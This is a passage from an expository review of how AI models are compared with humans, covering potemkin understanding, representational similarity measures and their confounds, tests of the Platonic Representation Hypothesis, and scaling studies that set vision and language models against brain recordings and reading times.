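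Using fewer weights, or none, made the true source easier to identify but made the models predict human choices less accurately. A researcher who picks the method that predicts best will therefore tend to pick one that is bad at telling models apart. The exact rates depend on these 20 models and this task, and Avitan and Golan do not extend them to brain recordings. Real comparisons are harder in one respect, because the mechanism that produced the human data is not among the candidates.

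### Right definitions, wrong uses

Matches on familiar questions can also be shallow. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied models that correctly explain a concept but cannot use it. They named this after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly facades with nothing behind them. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognized that its own words did not rhyme.

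They first explain why exams work for people. A short exam covers only a fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will repeat the mistake from one haiku to the next, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them must be *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but differs from *f*\* elsewhere. A keystone would be a valid test for models if they could misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do, but this is not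 guaranteed.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as the basic sign of understanding. The models then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, write examples that met given conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks.

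The reported failure rate for judging examples, 0.55, is twice the share of questions the models got wrong, which was about 27.5%. The error rate is doubled so that 1 equals guessing, which would be wrong half the time.

Another test asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge their own answer. On the same doubled scale, inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same concept. The behavior fits this conclusion, but a model might also represent a concept such as rhyme consistently and fail to apply it while writing a poem word by word. Only examining the model's internal representations could distinguish these two explanations.

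One objection is that a definition is too weak a keystone. A student can memorize the quadratic formula without being able to use it, so a teacher would also ask for a few worked examples. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by also requiring correct answers to several questions about examples, and found only modest improvement on further questions. Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that they judge nobody who understood the concept would make. They did not give people the full set of tasks, so the claim that these failures are inhuman is less secure than the failure rates. Those rates were measured on models from 2024 and early 2025 and may not hold for current ones.

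### Choosing inputs that separate mechanisms

A match is weak evidence if a rival mechanism would probably produce it too, as with the model that learned by imitation. Suppose a human-like mechanism would give a certain answer with probability 0.8, and a rival mechanism with probability 0.75. Observing that answer multiplies the odds in favor of the human-like mechanism by 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07. If the rival's probability were 0.2, the same answer would multiply the odds by 4. About 21 straight matches on independent items of the first kind would provide as much evidence as one match on an item of the second kind. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing stimuli on which the candidate models disagree, and think smarter sampling matters at least as much as the number of trials.

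Unfamiliar inputs help because a model is less likely to have learned the human answer to them. The silhouettes and the human responses to them have been public for years, so recent models may have seen them in training. *LAION-C* (2025) uses new kinds of image distortion to test models trained on huge collections of web images, and reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for agreement between models and people. Each image had only one human answer, so agreement among people can't be measured from those answers. For language models, rewording a familiar question can easily make it less familiar. Lin notes that changes in wording too trivial to matter to people can alter a model's answer.

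Error patterns are most useful on items of medium difficulty. If everyone gets an item right, there are no errors to compare, and if everyone is guessing, the errors are random. Recording each observer's wrong answer would also distinguish a person who answered "dog" from a network that answered "oven" on the same item.

Pictures with conflicting cues can test which of two mechanisms a system relies on. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a system that relies on shape will answer "cat" and one that relies on texture will answer "elephant". When people choose one of the two, they follow shape 96% of the time. The CLIP model that Wolff and colleagues studied did so 60% of the time. This percentage excludes answers that match neither cue, so a model could score highly even if most of its answers matched neither.

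Blurring the pictures also made the CLIP model follow shape more often, because the blur removed the fine texture. A high score could therefore mean that a network prefers shape or that it can't see the texture. Testing it on textures coarse enough to survive the blur, such as broad zebra stripes filling the outline of a cat, could show which explanation is right. A network that had only lost the fine detail might still answer "zebra", while one that relied on shape would answer "cat".

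## How to measure whether representations are similar

A model can pick the same odd one out as people while relying on different features, so researchers also compare internal activity directly. This is difficult because two systems may have different numbers of units, and a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other. The common measures avoid this problem in different ways and discard different information.

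### Four common measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each system, a researcher calculates how dissimilar each pair of inputs is, for example as 1 minus the correlation between their activation patterns, and then checks how well the two systems' lists of dissimilarities agree. The table shows an invented example with three photographs. The human dissimilarities could come from ratings or brain recordings.

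| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| cat–car | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| dog–car | 0.9 | 0.7 |

One way to score the agreement is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / number of comparisons

Each comparison takes two of the pairs, such as dog–cat and cat–car, and counts as an agreement if the same pair is more dissimilar in both systems. All three comparisons here are agreements, so the rank correlation is 1, even though none of the numbers match. But three pairs have only six possible rankings, so a model that ranked them at random would match people one time in six. A fourth photograph would make six pairs and 720 possible rankings, reducing that chance to one in 720.

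Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. For each system, the researcher builds a table with a row and a column for every input. Each entry is the sum of the unit-by-unit products of two inputs' activations. Centering then shifts the entries so that every row and column sums to zero. If *K* and *L* are the centered tables for the two systems,

CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

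This applies the cosine similarity used earlier for two rows of activations to two whole tables. If we treat the dissimilarities in the example as squared distances, the CKA between people and the model is 0.98. It is slightly below 1 because the model places the animals slightly farther apart, and the car closer to them, than people do.

Mutual nearest neighbors is a measure that uses only the closest inputs. For each of the *n* inputs, the researcher finds the *k* nearest others in each system and calculates what share of them the two systems have in common:

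overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*

Here *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the sets of neighbors of input *i* in the two systems, and |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| is the number of inputs in both sets. In the example, the nearest neighbors are the same for people and the model. The dog's is the cat, the cat's is the dog, and the car's is the cat. The overlap with *k* = 1 is therefore 1, but random choices would give 0.5 on average because each photograph has only two possible neighbors.

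Comparisons with brain recordings often use linear prediction. Researchers look for weights *W* that turn the network's activations *X* into the recorded activity *Y*, by minimizing

Σ(*Y* − *XW*)² + λΣ*W*²

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. They then apply the weights to new inputs and correlate the predicted activity with the recorded activity, which gives the model's neural predictivity. The new inputs are essential. Without a penalty, a layer of 4,000 units can usually reproduce any recordings of 1,000 images perfectly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the same point about convergence between models, which can become a near-trivial finding on a small sample if the comparison allows flexible enough linear maps.

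| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with rank correlation | The order of the dissimilarities | Their exact sizes, and which units produce them |
| Linear CKA | The relative sizes of the similarities | Overall scale, and any rotation that mixes the units but preserves distances |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Which inputs are closest to each input | All distances, and relations outside the neighborhoods |
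| Linear prediction | Whether weighted sums of one system's activations reproduce the other's | How prominent each feature is in the first system, and features the second one lacks |

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images to see which measures track behavior. Linear CKA was among the measures that agreed best with similarity in the models' classifications, while linear prediction agreed only moderately. On pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, linear prediction did not noticeably separate trained networks from untrained ones. A high score from linear prediction is therefore weak evidence that two systems would behave alike.

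### High scores from different features

None of the four measures shows which property of the inputs produced the activations. Suppose the dog in the example lay on a white rug, the cat lay on a gray rug and the car stood on a gray road. A model that sorted photographs by background could represent the two rugs as most alike and the gray rug as closer to the road than the white one. It could then produce the same dissimilarities as in the table, giving it a rank correlation of 1 with people. Using more photographs would make a chance match less likely, but it would not reveal that the model relied on backgrounds if the animals were always indoors and the cars always outside.

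Background is a confound here, meaning that it varies together with the property of interest. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* how much confounds can raise RSA scores. They describe a "mimic effect", in which systems that respond to different features produce similar patterns of dissimilarity, and a "modulation effect", in which the score for the same two systems changes with the inputs.

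Their simplest demonstration compares two systems that use known formulas to compute the similarity of points on a plane. The first uses the distance between two points. The second uses the angle between them as seen from the origin, so it treats (1, 1) and (10, 10) as identical although they are far apart. The researchers arranged points standing for birds and bicycles so that points close together also lay in similar directions, and the two systems' similarities correlated strongly. They arranged points standing for dogs and airplanes differently, and the correlation between the same two systems was low.

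The researchers then trained image networks to sort photographs into ten categories. One network learned from ordinary photographs, and another from copies in which the position of a single added pixel revealed the category. The second network came to rely entirely on the pixel, with perfect accuracy when it was present and near-chance accuracy when it was absent. The researchers had placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network treated as similar. On photographs with the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the ordinary network's similarities, or when the photographs had no added pixels.

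The same method worked with brain recordings. Dujmović and colleagues added small patches to pictures that other researchers had shown to macaques. They placed the patches according to how much recordings from the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, differed from picture to picture. A network that relied only on the patches matched the recordings as well as one trained on natural images.

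The researchers used the target dissimilarities to decide where to put the pixels and patches, so these results might seem rigged. Their last study used only the ordinary hierarchy of categories instead. They put pixels for living things near the bottom of the picture and pixels for objects near the top, with further groupings for humans, animals, faces and bodies. A network that relied on these pixels matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. The match was significantly worse when the researchers gave each category a random position. Natural confounds could easily follow the same hierarchy, since dogs probably look more like cats than like airplanes in color and texture as well as in shape.

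These experiments show that two systems can have a high RSA score without sharing features. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show that confounds explain any published match between networks and brains. When applying Bayes's rule, the results are a reason to assign a higher probability to a match when features are not shared, but they do not measure that probability.

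A better test would separate properties that usually go together, as the triplet of giraffe, mouse and car did. A researcher could add photographs of a car on a white rug and a dog on a road, and see which one the model represents as more similar to the original dog. Dujmović and colleagues recommend a similar approach, writing down the dissimilarities that each hypothesis predicts and comparing them with the system's. Such tests only work for properties that someone has thought to test, and natural photographs differ in too many ways to list.

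Some philosophers hold that representations get their meaning from their relations to each other. On that view, two systems with the same pattern of similarities have the same representations by definition, whatever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the pattern still depends on which images the researcher chose. The view also does little to make a model legible. If a model sorts images by background, for example, someone needs to know that to predict how it will treat a dog on a road.

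### The argument from convergence

A more ambitious argument for human-like representations starts from comparisons between models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are like shadows of a deeper reality. In this analogy, photographs and captions are different shadows of the same world. If capable systems converge because there is only one world to represent, human minds may have converged on the same representation, and models may be approaching ours. This reasoning resembles contravariance and the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is the idea that very different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.

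To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors a vision model and a language model shared. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbors with the vision models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge with each other, and even with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

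The agreement is well above chance but far from complete. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on the same 1,024 items. On average, the two models shared 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbors, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

### Scores that rise by chance

More capable models also tend to be larger, and size can raise a similarity score even if two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens, one that depends on a model's width (the number of units in a layer) and one that depends on its depth (the number of layers).

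The effect of width is easiest to see with random numbers. Suppose two unrelated systems each have *d* units, whose activations for *n* inputs are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The correlation between a unit in one system and a unit in the other will rarely be exactly zero, and its square will average about 1/*n*. CKA adds up such squares over all *d*² pairs of units, so positive and negative accidents cannot cancel, and the total is about *d*²/*n*. CKA then divides this by the corresponding total within each system, which is larger by about *d* because every unit correlates perfectly with itself:

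chance CKA ≈ (*d*²/*n*) / (*d* + *d*²/*n*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*)

The chance overlap of *k* nearest neighbors is *k*/(*n* − 1), which does not depend on width. The table compares the two for 1,000 inputs.

| Width | Chance CKA | Chance overlap of ten neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The CKA similarity between these random systems would rise steeply with width. The chance level is usually lower for real activations, because they vary much more in some directions than in others, but it can still grow from one model to the next.

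Deeper models are more likely to appear similar by accident, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Suppose each comparison has a 1% chance of producing a high similarity score by accident, independently of the rest. Two four-layer models have 16 pairs of layers and a 15% chance of at least one such score, while two 24-layer models have 576 pairs and a chance above 99%. Neighboring layers resemble each other in practice, so the real increase is smaller.

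Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, and then recompute the score. If the original analysis took the best match over all layers, they also take the best match after each shuffle. Repeating this many times shows what scores arise without any real correspondence. They set a threshold, *c*, that such scores exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescale the observed score *s*:

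calibrated score = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), or 0 if *s* is below *c*

For example, a small model with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 would have a calibrated score of 0.20. A larger model with a score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65 would have a calibrated score of 0.14, which is lower than the small model's even though its raw score is higher.

The researchers applied this test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability ranking and its linear CKA with the vision models was 0.86, and calibration reduced it to 0.45. The correlation for nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so more capable language models shared more neighbors with the vision models but did not match them on how close those neighbors were. Gröger and colleagues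 therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge only on these local neighborhood relationships. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which would also imply local convergence.

The calibration may itself have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the chance level of CKA differs between layers because it depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. After each shuffle, the best match tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that really match best. In the example above, suppose the larger model's 0.70 came from a pair of layers whose own threshold was 0.50, while other layers had raised the overall threshold to 0.65. Calibrated against its own threshold,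 that pair would score 0.40, twice the smaller model's score.

Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score over all layers, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
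| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold followed the highest chance level in all four families. Pythia, whose trend persisted after calibration, was the only family whose raw score grew faster than that level. When the researchers instead compared the models at a preset layer, in the middle or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family.

This reopens the question of global convergence but does not settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six. The trends also depended on how the researchers prepared the activations. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, omitting a step that clips extreme values changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the nearest-neighbor trend from 0.84 to −0.92. Even the nearest-neighbor result, which survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration, is therefore sensitive to how the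 activations are prepared.

### How much structure models share

The meaning of an overlap in neighbors depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbors of a car may simply be other vehicles. In a much larger collection, its nearest neighbors in a vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbors of its caption in a language model might be captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap remained stable when they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbors. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the contents of each category differently.

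Their results also weaken the claim that models' representations become more similar as the models improve. Overlap rose much less with language ability in a collection of a million items than in the original 1,024. Even on the original items, it leveled off among more recent language models.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the change in scale. Ten neighbors are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but the nearest 0.00007% of 15 million, so the larger test requires agreement on much finer distinctions. Their measurements on collections of 256 to 16,384 images suggest that enlarging a collection does not automatically reduce overlap. Each doubling reduced the overlap by about a third for a typical vision–language pair, by about 14% for a typical pair of vision models, and by less than 1% for language models that differed only in their random starting parameters.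 Systems that share fine distinctions can therefore keep their overlap as the collection grows, but vision and language models mostly did not. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the shared structure is coarse.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether convergence is only local. The paper distinguishes structure, meaning which items are related, from geometry, meaning how far apart they are. Nearest neighbors measure local structure and CKA measures global geometry, so a difference between their results could come from the change in scale or from the change from structure to geometry. To measure global structure, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Two models score well if their trees share many links. Across the 204 model pairs, this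 score generally rose with capability even after calibration, much as neighbor overlap did.

They then added a requirement that distances agree. Each link or neighbor that two models shared received a weight of

exp(−|ln(*a*/*b*)| / *t*)

where *a* and *b* are the two models' rescaled distances and *t* is the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at a tolerance of 1 and 0.39 at 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.1, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbors and to 35% for trees. Some decline was inevitable, since the weights can only lower a score. The more informative result is that the rise with capability also flattened as the requirement became stricter, for both measures. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on structure much more than on geometry.

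The evidence for global structure is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models, so the tree score mostly repeats a local measure. In at least 93% of model pairs, the models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

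The best-supported form of convergence is therefore agreement on which items are neighbors, in collections small enough that neighbors may share little more than a broad category. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that nobody can assess a claim of convergence until it specifies what is being compared and what counts as equivalent. Details relevant to judging such a claim include the inputs, the number of neighbors, the layers chosen and the level of agreement expected by chance.

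### From models to people

Two models can be similar to each other without both being similar to people. If their dissimilarities correlate at 0.7, and the first model's also correlate at 0.7 with people's, the second model's correlation with people's could still be about zero. In the tests of shared errors, CORnet-S likewise made errors similar to ResNet-50's but not to people's.

Models' representations can also be similar to each other for reasons that do not apply to people, such as similar designs, similar training methods and overlapping training data. In the tests with captions, part of the similarity may come from people having written the captions and chosen what to photograph, since a vision model and a language model could both learn human categories from such data. That would be evidence for human-like representations, but it would support the explanation that models learn them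 from human-made data, not the idea that every capable system converges on the same representation of reality.

Coarse agreement may also not be enough for an audit. Lies and honest mistakes are both false statements, and a model could represent them similarly. An auditor looking for deception needs to know whether the model distinguishes them, which a match in broad categories would not show.

A system's representations can agree with people's without being legible, because a similarity score does not show what any feature stands for. Landau and Keren (2026) illustrate this in *The Concept of Representation in ML* with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees either a dog or a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. The similarity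 score between two systems with this state would be the same in either case.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses an internal state and how that use helps the system succeed at its tasks. If the state makes a model answer "dog", and training penalized that answer whenever the animal was a horse, the state more plausibly represents dogs. Finding this out requires tracing how the model gets from the state to the answer.

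## What scaling does to behavior and to representations

A larger model may be more human-like than a smaller one in its behavior, its representations or both. An experiment that measures only one cannot show whether the other also became more human-like. Comparing models from different developers reveals little about the effect of scale, because the models usually differ in design and training data as well as size. The most informative experiments deliberately vary scale and measure how human-like both behavior and representations are in the same networks.

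### Six hundred vision networks

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 image networks under controlled conditions, varying the number of parameters and the number of training images separately. They built one standard design at widths from a sixteenth of the usual to four times the usual. The images came from two labeled collections, ImageNet and EcoSet, and the training sets ranged from one image per category to the whole collection.

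To score a network's behavior, Gokce and Schrimpf trained a simple classifier to name objects from the network's activations on 2,160 labeled images. They then measured how well the classifier's pattern of confusions on 240 new images matched people's. In an early summary of the project, they describe this as testing whether a model makes the same mistakes as humans on the same images.

They scored a network's representations by how well a linear model could use them to predict recordings from four areas of the macaque visual system. Visual information reaches these areas in the order V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). Each score is a share of the highest value the data allow, so 1 is a perfect match.

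The researchers then fitted curves that relate each score, *S*, to training compute, *C*. The version they published at the ICML conference in 2025 gives

behavior: *S* = 1 − 1.4 *C*^−0.06

neural predictivity: *S* = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^−0.16

where *C* is in units of 10¹³ operations. The first number in each formula is the plateau that the score approaches as compute grows. For a network trained with 10¹⁹ operations, *C* is 10⁶ and *C*^−0.06 is about 0.437, so the behavioral score is 1 − 1.4 × 0.437, or about 0.39. The table gives the results for three amounts of compute.

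| Training operations | Behavior | Neural predictivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The last thousandfold increase in compute raises the behavioral score by 0.21 and the neural score by 0.04. At 10²² operations, the neural score is within 0.02 of its plateau, while the behavioral score is still 0.40 short of a perfect match.

The gains from scale were smallest in V1, larger in each later area of the visual system, and largest for behavior. Extra images helped more than extra parameters. With ten times the compute, the estimated best allocation is about five times as many training samples and about twice as many parameters.

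The two scores also differ before training. Every untrained network had a behavioral score of almost zero, but some already predicted brain activity to a degree. These were mainly convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Part of the neural score therefore comes from a network's design, which leaves less for training to add.

Gokce and Schrimpf checked whether the split between behavior and neural predictivity depended on learning from labels. They trained ResNets with SimCLR, which uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image. Behavior again kept improving with compute while neural predictivity leveled off.

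### Where the data end

The curves extend beyond the networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained. A follow-up study of the same networks, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), allows a rough estimate of where the data stop. It reports that the most compute-intensive ResNet needs 8.0 × 10¹⁶ operations to process its training images once. Learning from the images takes about three times as many operations as processing them, and the ResNets went through their images 100 times, so training this one took about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

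The most compute-intensive vision transformer needs 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per pass. These networks were trained with their original developers' recipes, so the number of passes may differ. A hundred passes would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and four hundred would take about 2 × 10²⁰. The measurements therefore probably end around 10²⁰. Most of the rise from 0.39 to 0.60 is a prediction about networks that the study did not train.

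The prediction that behavior will approach a perfect match is even weaker, because it depends on the shape of the curve. A curve that levels off at 0.85 can agree with the published one at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, differ from it by less than 0.01 between those points, and give 0.58 instead of 0.60 at 10²². Measurements this scattered could hardly be used to distinguish the two curves, though only the published one approaches a perfect match. Even on that curve, a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations.

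The fits also changed between versions of the study. In the 2024 preprint, the behavioral curve gives 0.51 at 10¹⁹ operations instead of 0.39, and the neural plateau is 0.43 instead of 0.48. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

The general pattern also appeared in 94 networks that others had trained, including CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from much larger collections of images. Extensive training again went with better behavioral scores, and neural predictivity again leveled off. These networks differ in many ways, so they are better evidence for the direction of the two trends than for the exact numbers.

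### Whether the plateau belongs to the networks

The behavioral score depends on a classifier that the experimenters trained, so it measures what someone could extract from a network's activations rather than the network's own answers. A network might carry the information that separates a bear from a dog without using it. The score also closely followed accuracy on ordinary object recognition, so some of the rise may simply come from large networks being right more often. But the neural score also uses a trained readout, so the readout alone cannot explain why one score kept rising and the other did not.

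The neural data are also limited. The V4 and IT recordings came from 88 and 168 electrodes in two monkeys, and the V1 and V2 data from about a hundred neurons in each area. The behavioral score compares networks with people, so a network could in principle behave more like a person without matching the macaque recordings any better.

In a follow-up study, Gokce and colleagues compared the networks with eight datasets, five of them from people. The human recordings came from fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain, and from EEG and MEG, which pick up electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. Neural predictivity leveled off in every dataset, so the plateau is unlikely to be peculiar to two monkeys. A dozen networks left out of the curve fitting, some much larger than those included, followed the same curves.

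It is harder to tell whether the plateau reflects the networks or the measure. With the same kind of linear readout and correction for noise, the score was 0.80 on one set of macaque recordings, 0.69 on one fMRI dataset and 0.25 on one EEG dataset, so the level of a plateau evidently depends on the recordings.

The score also depends on how many images the experimenters use to fit the readout, rising by a roughly constant amount each time that number was multiplied by ten. With unlimited data, the fitted curves approach a perfect score for four of the datasets and level off at about 0.8 and just above 0.9 for two others. These are also extrapolations, but they show that 0.48 is not a fixed limit on how well such networks can match a brain.

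A readout fitted on too few images might also hide real differences between networks, because a better network has little room to score higher when the quality of the fit limits the score. But Gokce and colleagues found the same leveling off with measures other than linear prediction, which counts against this explanation. Settling the question would require repeating the scaling curves with several sizes of fitting set to see whether the large networks pull ahead as the fit improves.

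### What larger networks still represent differently

A plateau in an average score does not show what is missing. Several vision studies come closer to locating the difference.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested networks on the odd-one-out task, taking each network's choices directly from its activations. The correlation between networks' ImageNet accuracy and their agreement with people was only 0.099, so accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in agreement. Accuracy did correlate with performance on a reference version of the task, in which category labels determined the right answers. More accurate networks were therefore better at grouping things by category, but hardly better at judging similarity as people do.

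The training objective (what a network learns to do with its images) had a larger effect. Networks with different designs but the same objective agreed with people about equally well, even when their accuracies differed considerably. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn to tell each image apart from others, agreed with people more than three methods that learn without such contrasts, even though those three had higher ImageNet accuracy. The amount and variety of training data may also matter, and in large models both tend to grow with the number of parameters. A larger model may therefore be more human-like because of its data or objective rather than its size.

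This seems to conflict with the steady rise in behavioral scores in Gokce and Schrimpf, but the tasks differ. Their classifier could discard most of a network's activations and use whatever separated the object categories. The odd-one-out task kept the network's own weighting of features, which may differ from people's even where the features are the same.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley et al., 2023) reports that the most accurate image networks predicted recordings from monkey inferotemporal cortex less well than some earlier, less accurate ones. Other studies found a plateau rather than a decline, and the choice of networks and recordings may explain the difference. Both results contradict the expectation that networks match the brain more closely as their recognition improves.

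Feather and colleagues (2023) looked for inputs that a network treats as identical and people do not. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, they recorded a network's activations at a chosen layer for an ordinary picture or sound. They then started from noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer. The network gave the result and the original the same label, but when the researchers used a late layer, people usually could not recognize the result.

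Other networks often failed to recognize these inputs too. This suggests that each network ignores some differences particular to it, in addition to those the task requires it to ignore. How well people recognized a network's matched inputs also had little to do with how well the network predicted brain activity on standard tests. Those tests use natural pictures and sounds, so they rarely include inputs to which people and the network respond differently.

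Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the properties behind odd-one-out choices in people and an image network. They generated choices from the network's activations and identified the dimensions that best explained them, as other researchers had done with human choices. People relied mostly on semantic dimensions, such as whether something is an animal or a tool. Visual dimensions, such as color, shape and texture, were more prominent in the network.

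The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel et al., 2025). The researchers trained versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabeled images, varying the model's size, the amount of training and the type of images, and compared them with fMRI and MEG recordings from people. All three factors increased the similarity, and the largest models trained on the kind of photographs people take came closest. Similarity to early visual areas appeared first, while similarity to later areas, including the prefrontal cortex, took much more training.

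The disagreement is smaller than it appears. A score can rise with every increase in size while approaching a plateau, and Gokce and colleagues found this pattern when they included DINOv3 among their test networks. Raugel and colleagues also covered brain areas beyond the visual pathway, where scores might keep rising with scale for longer. Their results do rule out the claim that scale has no effect on brain similarity in modern networks.

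### Reading times and language models

Reading offers a detailed measure of behavior for language models. People slow down at words they did not expect, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*(word given the preceding words)

A word has a surprisal of 1 bit if a model gives it a probability of 1/2, and 6 bits if the probability is 1/64. If a model's expectations resemble a reader's, its surprisal should be high where the reader slows down. Researchers test this by predicting reading times from each word's length and frequency, then measuring how much adding surprisal improves the prediction.

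Early language models fitted reading times better as they grew. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found the reverse among larger models, which predicted text better but reading times worse. One cause was that they gave rare words, such as names, too high a probability to match how long readers spend on them. For example, a large model trained on many pages about a small village may give the surname of its little-known mayor a probability of 1/2 in an article, while most readers have never seen the name and pause at it.

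*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) argues that this conclusion depends on which layer of the model is measured. Earlier studies had taken surprisal from the final layer, which produces the model's actual prediction. Kuribayashi and colleagues also computed it from earlier layers, using the logit lens. A model's last step turns activations into word probabilities, and the logit lens applies that step to the activations of an intermediate layer. They did this for 21 models, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and compared the results with 15 sets of human data.

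Surprisal from the internal layers of larger models fitted the human data at least as well as surprisal from smaller models. The best layer depended on the measure. The table shows the improvement in fit at different depths for the Natural Stories collection. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each new word. In the Maze task, they choose between two possible next words, which takes longer and requires a fuller understanding. Higher numbers mean a better fit, but they can only be compared within a column.

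| Layers used | Self-paced reading | Maze task |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Third fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

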